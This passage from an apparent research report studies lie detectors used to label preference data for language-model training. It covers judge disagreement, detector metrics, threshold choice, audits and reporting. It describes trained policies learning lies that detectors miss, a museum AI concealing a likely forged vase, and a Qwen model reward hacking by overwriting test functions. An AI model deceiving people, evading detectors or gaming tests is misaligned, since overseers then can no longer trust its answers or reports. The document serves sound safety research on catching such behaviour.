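Even checking every response gives only an estimate of how many are lies, because a judge has to decide which ones are. In the 2025 and 2026 experiments, the language model GPT-4o judged the trained policies, and its decisions depended on the instructions it was given. The 8B policy trained at t = 70% had a deception rate of 57.5% under the 2025 instructions and 74% under the 2026 ones.

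Hollinsworth and colleagues had a human annotator label the responses on which the two sets of instructions disagreed, without seeing either verdict. For the policy's responses, the annotator agreed with the 2026 instructions in 28 of 33 cases. In a typical case, a museum's AI knows that a prized Ming vase is probably counterfeit. When the curator asks whether the collection is ready for a gala, the AI replies that all is going smoothly and praises a new desk. The 2025 instructions classified this answer as truthful.

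The result was less one-sided for the other models. For the original model, the human agreed with the 2026 instructions in 15 of 27 cases and with the 2025 ones in 10. For the reference model, the human agreed with the 2026 instructions in 12 of 21 cases and with the 2025 ones in 9. The last column of the table uses the human's label where the two verdicts differed and the shared verdict elsewhere.

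| 8B model | 2025 instructions | 2026 instructions | With the human's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.5% | 30.0% | 25.5% |
| Reference model, t = 70% | 39.0% | 47.0% | about 45% |
| Policy, t = 70% | 57.5% | 74.0% | 71.5% |

The deception rate rises by 34 percentage points from the original model to the policy under the 2025 instructions, and by 46 with the human's labels. The 2025 instructions gave a nearly correct rate for the original model but one far too low for the policy, because training had taught the policy the kinds of lie those instructions tend to miss. A judge's sensitivity can therefore fall during training even if the judge stays the same, and a correction based on the original model's responses would not fix this. The human labels come from one annotator, who did not check the responses on which the two verdicts agreed.

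Other datasets have similar problems. Hopkins and colleagues first labelled lies automatically, for example when a model changed its answer under pressure. About 25% of the labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed them with full information about each case. The figure was 46% for one type, in which a model may judge a text differently if told it wrote the text. GPT-5 agreed with a human on eight of ten factual lies, but with so few examples the true rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

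The UK researchers also re-examined a published test set of lies from a Llama model. An automated check disagreed with 34% of the labels for lies and 13% of those for honest answers. These disagreement rates are far larger than the differences between a good detector and a very good one, though they are not error rates, because the check can be wrong too.

Label errors limit how high a sensitivity anyone can verify. If 1% of the "lies" in a test set are really truthful, a perfect detector will pass them and appear to have a sensitivity of 99%. Hollinsworth and colleagues' judge agreed with a human on 86% of 50 DolusChat responses, with a 95% interval of 76% to 94%. That agreement is high enough to distinguish a policy that lies in 15% of its answers from one that lies in 74%, but not a detector that misses 1% of lies from one that misses 0.1%.

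An automated judge is also a poor substitute for experts in the random checks. With one lie among 980 passed responses, a judge that mislabelled only 1% of truthful responses as lies would do so about ten times for every real lie it caught. Experts would have to review every response it labelled a lie, and they would still not see any lies it missed.

### What each measure leaves out

The evaluations use different measures of a detector, and each leaves something out.

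| Measure | Meaning | Depends on the threshold? | Depends on the base rate? | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, t | share of lies caught | yes | no | wrong flags |
| Balanced accuracy | average of t and 1 − q | yes | no | which error is more common |
| AUC | chance that a random lie scores above a random truth | no | no | how well the chosen threshold works |
| Disagreement share, D | share of all responses mislabelled | yes | yes | which error is more common |

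When half of all responses are lies, balanced accuracy equals 1 − D, so, like D and the Matthews correlation coefficient, it hardly differs between t = 91% and t = 99% for Cundy and Gleave's detector. When lies are rare, one detector can have worse balanced accuracy than another but a lower D. At f = 1%, a detector that flags nothing has a balanced accuracy of only 50%, but its D of 1% is slightly lower than that of the detector at t = 91%.

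AUC is useful for comparing detectors before anyone has chosen a threshold. Hopkins and colleagues report it for this reason, since a detector may rank responses well even if its scores are badly calibrated. But labels come from a particular threshold, and the UK results show that a reasonable AUC guarantees little about them. AUC also averages over all false-positive rates, most of which are too high for a developer to use when lies are rare.

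Sensitivity is the only one of the four that directly gives the share of lies that get through, but it should be reported with the number of lies it was measured on. A sensitivity of 99% from 325 lies is much weaker evidence than the same figure from 58,500. Sensitivity should also be reported separately for each kind of lie, which makes the samples smaller. For example, the 2% for uninstructed lies from the 70B model was measured on 122 lies, of which the detector caught two or three.

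## How should thresholds, audits and rebalancing be chosen?

A developer who labels training data with a lie detector must choose the detector's threshold, what to do with flagged responses, and how hard to search for lies among the rest. The second choice affects only the lies the detector caught and the honest responses it flagged by mistake. Missed lies keep the highest reward unless someone lowers the threshold or searches for them.

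### Choosing a threshold by expected harm

Minimising the disagreement share treats a missed lie and a wrong flag as equally harmful, but the experiments suggest that missed lies are much worse. GRPO policies mostly lied when the detector missed about 30% of lies, whereas wrongly rejecting half of all truths did little harm. Provost and Fawcett's rule accounts for this by setting the threshold where the ROC curve's slope is (1−f)c_W / (f·c_M), where c_M is the harm from a missed lie and c_W is the harm from a wrong flag.

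Suppose a missed lie does ten times as much harm as a wrong flag. The table shows the resulting harm for 120,000 responses at the error rates of Cundy and Gleave's detector, with each wrong flag counted as 1.

| t | q | Harm at f = 50% | Harm at f = 10% | Harm at f = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0.1% | 192,100 | 38,500 | 4,000 |
| 91% | 1% | 54,600 | 11,900 | 2,300 |
| 99% | 10% | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
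| 99.8% | 25% | 16,200 | 27,200 | 29,700 |

On balanced data, t = 91% has the lowest disagreement share of the four (5.0%, against 5.5% at t = 99%) but does more than four times as much harm as t = 99%. In the bell-curve model, the least harmful threshold has a sensitivity of about 99% and flags 14% of truths. At a base rate of 10%, there are nine truths for every lie, which nearly cancels the tenfold difference in harm between the two kinds of error. The least harmful sensitivity is then about 96%, the same as for balanced data when both errors are equally harmful. At a base rate of 1%, it is about 86%, while a sensitivity of 66% gives the fewest errors.

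The ratio of ten is only an example, and nobody has measured the real one. Measured by comparisons won, the ratio is only 1.6, since a missed lie usually raises a lie's chance of winning by 61 percentage points and a wrong flag raises it by 38. The trained policies' behaviour suggests a much higher ratio.

Under expert review, a wrong flag costs one review, c_R, and so does a caught lie. Catching one more lie therefore saves c_M − c_R, and the slope becomes (1−f)c_R / (f·(c_M − c_R)). If a missed lie costs ten times as much as a review, the effective cost ratio is nine instead of ten, so the threshold hardly moves.

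More seriously, the formula gives every missed lie the same weight. Deception in the GRPO runs rose abruptly as sensitivity fell, so an extra missed lie probably does far more harm near that jump than elsewhere. It seems safer to set a minimum sensitivity from trial training runs, then use the formula only to decide whether to go higher.

The developer also has to choose which error rate to fix. Cundy and Gleave usually set a target for q and point out that developers have an economic incentive to keep it low, even if this lowers t. With a poor detector, fixing q leads to many missed lies that nobody sees, while fixing t leads to many wrong flags that expert reviewers will soon notice.

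### What to do with flagged responses

The table compares four ways of handling flags and gives the number of expert reviews each requires for 60,000 lies and 60,000 truths at t = 99% and q = 10%. These counts exclude the labels needed to train the detector.

| Handling | Caught lies | Wrong flags | Missed lies | Passed truths | Expert reviews | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | low reward | corrected | unchanged | unchanged | 65,400 | lie-detector experiments of 2025 and 2026 |
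| Automatic rejection | low reward | low reward | unchanged | unchanged | 0 | the same experiments, with fewer runs |
| Dropping flagged pairs | removed | removed | the only lies left | removed if paired with a flagged response | 0 | a related test on programming problems |
| Mixing by score | low reward | mostly corrected | unchanged | unchanged | about 24,500 | none |

At high sensitivity, automatic rejection left about as little undetected deception as expert review, so expert review of every flag is hard to justify on balanced data like DolusChat. It is easier to justify when lies are rare or when the detector flags nearly every truthful answer on some topic.

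Dropping flagged pairs from data like DolusChat would teach the reward model to prefer lies. Every pair there contains one lie, so the only pairs left would be those in which the detector missed the lie and passed the truth, and the lie wins 73% of these. At t = 99% and q = 10%, about 530 of the 58,500 pairs would remain. A more sensitive detector would leave fewer pairs without lowering the share that the lie wins. In ordinary data, most of the remaining pairs would contain two truths, but the reward model would still see no lies that an expert had rejected.

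*Steering RL Training*, an experiment from December 2025, compared dropping flagged answers from reinforcement learning with penalising them. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems with a loophole that let the model's code overwrite the function that ran the tests. After training without any safeguard, the model exploited the loophole in about 79% of its answers. With a perfectly accurate monitor, penalising flagged answers reduced this to about 0%, and dropping them reduced it to 0.9%. Dropping them did not discourage related behaviour, and the model increasingly tried to overwrite the tests even in correct answers.

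The researchers then flipped some of the monitor's verdicts to lower its accuracy to 90% or 70%. Penalties still prevented more cheating than dropping flagged examples did, but they also reduced the model's programming ability more. Each setting had only three runs. For lie detection, the result suggests that dropping flagged answers protects truthful ones from wrong flags but discourages lying less.

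Mixing by score means trusting the detector only when it is very confident, as Cundy and Gleave suggest. For example, a developer could automatically reject responses above the strict threshold (t = 68%, q = 0.1%) and send experts those between the strict and loose thresholds (loose: t = 99%, q = 10%). On balanced data, the detector would reject 40,800 lies and 60 truths, leaving experts 18,600 lies and 5,940 truths to review. Experts would review 62% fewer responses than if they checked every flag, but 60 truths would be wrongly labeled as lies. If the strict threshold catches only 50% of lies, as the full ROC curve suggests, the reduction is 46%.

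The saving is small when lies are rare, because most responses between the two thresholds are then truthful. At f = 1%, experts would review about 12,100 responses instead of 13,100.

### Why oversampling backfires

Practitioners often treat class imbalance by oversampling, which repeats examples from the rare group, or by upweighting, which makes each rare example count for more. Both methods rely on the rare examples having correct labels. Missed lies are rare but mislabelled, because the cheap labeller has marked them as better than the truth.

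If missed lies count k times and caught lies once, the balance between them is the same as for a detector with a sensitivity of

t / (t + k(1−t)).

With t = 99%, giving missed lies a weight of 10 lowers the detected share of lies, by weight, to 91%. A weight of 99 makes the two groups equal and lowers the share to 50%. GRPO policies mostly lied at sensitivities that low. Repeating the same 600 missed lies is not quite as bad as having 60,000 different ones, because the copies contain no new information about what missed lies have in common. But the copies still make "missed" a better guess when the reward model is unsure. Cundy and Gleave's categorical reward model, which learned about missed lies more efficiently, generally led to more deception.

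A developer can't deliberately oversample the lies that the detector missed, because they don't know which passed responses are lies. Some training methods could still do so by accident, because they give extra weight to examples the model gets wrong. A reward model that has learned to prefer truths will get the winning lies wrong, including the missed ones.

Upweighting caught lies would be safer. At t = 90%, giving each caught lie a weight of 11 produces the same balance as a sensitivity of 99%. But the number of missed lies would stay the same, so a reward model able to recognise them could still learn to reward them. Under automatic rejection, honest responses flagged by mistake would also get the extra weight. None of the lie-detector experiments tested upweighting.

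### Rare examples in the detector's own training data

When the developer trains the detector itself, the rare lies have correct labels because an expert has checked them, so the developer is right to use them as fully as possible.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained detectors for spam e-mail and for dishonest answers from the MASK benchmark, using only 1 to 10 positive examples (examples of the behaviour to be caught). They compared training sets with equal numbers of positive and negative examples to sets that used all the available negatives, 1,750 for spam and 340 for MASK.

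Using all the negatives raised the average AUC of the five best types of detector by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on MASK. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain was at most 0.007. Tyagi and Heimersheim also weighted the two classes equally in the training loss for their linear detectors. That kind of upweighting would do harm in the preference data.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini write more spam messages based on the real ones. Doubling the number of positives this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Using generated messages to increase the positives by a factor of 10 or 20 made the detectors worse, apparently because they learned the style of those messages.

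These results could make detectors much cheaper when deception is rare. At f = 1%, an expert would need to check about 1,000 randomly chosen responses to find ten lies, and would also confirm about 990 truths. The developer should use those checked truths as negatives rather than unchecked responses, because 1,750 random unchecked responses would contain about 17 lies, more than the ten known ones, all labelled truthful. A detector trained on ten lies may also recognise only lies like those ten. In Tyagi and Heimersheim's tests, the extra negatives slightly reduced the share of spam caught in text messages, which the detectors had not been trained on.

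### Searching for wrong labels automatically

Another common remedy is to train a model on the noisy data, use it to find labels that look wrong, and then remove or recheck those examples. Chibane, George and colleagues (2025) show in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* that models tend to be underconfident about rare classes, so a filter based on confidence can flag correctly labeled rare examples as errors.

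Researchers tested a filter for mislabelled data on text messages, about 90% of them legitimate, that had been labelled by simple keyword rules. The five messages it rated most likely to be mislabelled all had the label "spam", and three of them really were spam. Removing all five would have made the rare class even smaller. The researchers then calibrated the model, adjusting its confidence to match how often it was right. The calibrated filter's top five included two spam messages that the rules had labelled legitimate. Calibration also improved the results across 19 datasets, and a few dozen examples were enough for it to help.

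A developer who cleans a detector's training data should therefore calibrate first, or the filter may discard the few confirmed lies. In preference data, the same bias against rare examples could help, because the developer wants to remove the rare cases in which a lie beats the truth. But the filter would catch these cases only while its model predicted that truths would win. If the model had learned which lies escape the detector, it would predict their wins, and the filter would leave them in the data.

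### Correcting for known error rates

If a checker's errors are random, a developer who knows its false acceptance rate a and its Youden's J can replace each reward r with

(r − a) / J,

which averages 0 for wrong answers and 1 for right ones. This is called a backward correction. It magnifies noise when J is small, and it gives every accepted answer the same corrected reward, right or wrong. A lie that passed the detector would still look exactly like a truth that passed.

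A forward correction requires only b, the rate of false rejections. For a lie detector, b is the false-positive rate q, which experts can measure by reviewing the detector's flags. But this correction doesn't fix the labels of missed lies.

Gupta and Joshi list the errors that researchers have tested these corrections and other remedies against. All the tests used verifiable rewards, so a false acceptance corresponds to a missed lie.

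| Remedy | Errors in the tests | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting for known error rates | random errors, rejections based on format, errors of real checkers | gains of 1.2–2.8 points with real checkers in one study and up to 6.7 in another | the forward correction failed on wrong labels that matched the model's own mistakes |
| A second checker for rejected answers | false rejections by rule-based checkers | gain of 2.6–2.8 points for 6% more time per step | nobody reported its false acceptances |
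| Retraining a judge on phrases that fool it | false acceptances the policy can trigger | prevented all eight collapses | new phrases still fooled it 9–31% of the time |
| A perfect checker at intervals | false acceptances the policy can trigger | prevented collapse if used every second step | the policy kept using the trigger |
| Rechecking the labels | wrong answers in the answer key | the only remedy that worked on them | corrects only what somebody rechecks |

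The corrections for known error rates are the easiest to apply, but nobody has tested them on errors that a policy can learn to trigger, which are the dangerous ones for a lie detector. Only seven of the 58 studies tested any defence against such errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. A developer could reasonably use a forward correction to recover some of the signal lost to wrong flags, but would still need to find missed lies.

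### Checking passed responses at random

Having experts check a random sample of the responses the detector passed is the most direct way to find the lies it missed. The developer can then correct the labels of those lies and estimate how many got through in total, although a precise estimate can take thousands of checks.

The corrections do little by themselves. At t = 99% and q = 10%, about 600 of the 54,600 passed responses in a balanced dataset are lies. If experts check 5% of the passed responses, they will find about 30 of the lies, and the other 570 will keep their high reward. Lies of the kind that pass the detector would still win about 70% of their comparisons.

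Upweighting can help here. If the developer gives each of the 30 corrected lies a weight of 20, to match the 1-in-20 sampling rate, they count as much as 600 lies. Missed and corrected lies together then win only about 42% of their weighted comparisons, so a reward model that had learned to recognise them would score them below the truth. Any weight above about 12 would have this effect. Nobody has tested this on lie-detector data, and with only 30 examples the reward model might memorise them or learn nothing about styles of lying absent from the sample.

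Checking the most suspicious passed responses finds more lies per check than checking at random. With the threshold at t = 91%, about one in 12 passed responses is a lie, but the rate is nearly half among the 10,200 passed responses that score above the t = 99% threshold. Gupta and Joshi also describe a study of models trained on their own majority answers. Obtaining correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted which problems to label, but not when they chose them at random.

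But targeted checks alone would never reach the lowest-scoring lies, which a policy is most likely to imitate. A developer could check suspicious responses at a high rate and the rest at a lower one. If the developer chooses randomly within each group, weighting each checked response by the inverse of its group's rate still gives an unbiased count of lies.

### Keeping a second detector out of training

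A developer can also reserve one detector solely for testing the finished policy. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, a forum post from March 2025, argues for this with an analogy. A prize for the first passer-by who can translate a phrase into French will probably go to a French speaker. If a poster announces the phrase in advance, anyone can look up the translation and win. Training against a detector similarly gives a model the chance to learn how to pass.

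In the post's example, a developer's training methods produce a misaligned model nine times out of ten. Suppose 90% of aligned models pass the detector's test and 10% of misaligned ones do. A model that passes then has a 50% chance of being aligned, up from 10%. One objection discussed in the post is that aligned models may be rarer and detectors worse. If only 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass, passing raises the chance to only about 2%.

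Repeated use also weakens the test. If a deceptive policy passes 10% of the time and the developer tries ten deceptive policies, the chance that at least one passes is 65%. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, argues that training objectives already contain many rough proxies for alignment, so in practice developers have to choose which ones to hold back. A developer's ability to measure alignment afterwards depends on what was left out of training.

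The reserve detector should make different mistakes from the one used for labelling. Hollinsworth and colleagues retrained their detector on the finished policies' activations and found nearly the same rate of undetected deception, so a second detector of the same kind may add little. Several AI judges may not help much either, since Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges provided only about as much independent evidence as two.

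Even the original detector can reveal some adaptation. Many lies from Cundy and Gleave's policy trained at t = 57% scored below the labelling threshold but well above truthful responses, so a lower threshold would have caught them, though it would also have flagged more truthful responses. Reading the responses can also help. One policy trained with a very weak KL penalty began every response with the same bracketed note about "responding with caution". However, a repeated template doesn't prove that the responses are lies. In the follow-up, the smallest Qwen model opened nearly all its responses with "Unfortunately", and many of them were truthful.

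### The 2025 recommendations and what has changed

Cundy and Gleave conclude that using a lie detector for labelling is safest under four conditions:

- The detector catches more than 90% of lies on the relevant kind of data.
- The policy learns off-policy, for example with DPO.
- Strong regularisation keeps the policy close to a trusted, honest reference model.
- The developer monitors the policy with something held out of the labelling process.

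The 2026 follow-up supports the first condition for models of up to 405 billion parameters, but it also shows that the result depends heavily on training the detector on the "relevant kind of data". If the preference data consists of the model's own responses, Hollinsworth and colleagues advise training the detector on those responses too, because wrong flags otherwise rise sharply. They think that getting representative training data for the detector is probably the main obstacle to adopting the method. The 90% figure comes from datasets of one size, and a larger dataset would contain more missed lies at the same sensitivity.

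The second condition has a drawback, since off-policy training usually produces weaker models. The follow-up tested only on-policy training, so it doesn't show whether DPO remains safer at larger scales. For the third condition, Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend holding the amount of drift constant rather than the penalty coefficient, because the same coefficient lets models of different sizes drift by different amounts. Their regression results also suggest checking how often the reference model lies before relying on it.

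Research on programming tasks strengthens the case for the fourth condition. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training.

### What a developer should report

To work out how many lies received a high reward, readers need to know not only the detector's sensitivity but also the base rate, both error rates measured on the training data, the number of responses in each of the four groups, and who labelled the responses. The table shows such a report for 120,000 responses, with experts reviewing every flagged response and a random 5% of passed responses.

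| Group | Responses | Source of the count | Who labelled them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught lies | 1,080 | complete expert review | experts |
| Wrong flags | 1,188 | complete expert review | experts |
| Missed lies | about 120 (95% interval 44 to 261) | six lies among 5,900 random checks | cheap labellers, except the six that experts corrected |
| Passed truths | about 117,600 | the remainder | cheap labellers, except about 5,900 that experts confirmed |

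These counts give a base rate of 1.0%, a false-positive rate of 1.0% and a sensitivity of 90%. The sensitivity could be anywhere from 81% to 96%, because the estimate depends on only six lies found by random checks. Under automatic rejection, experts would also have to check a random sample of flagged responses.

For checkers used in reinforcement learning, Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. This would also suit lie detectors, because a policy that has learned to evade a detector will produce lies that the detector catches less often than those in the training data.
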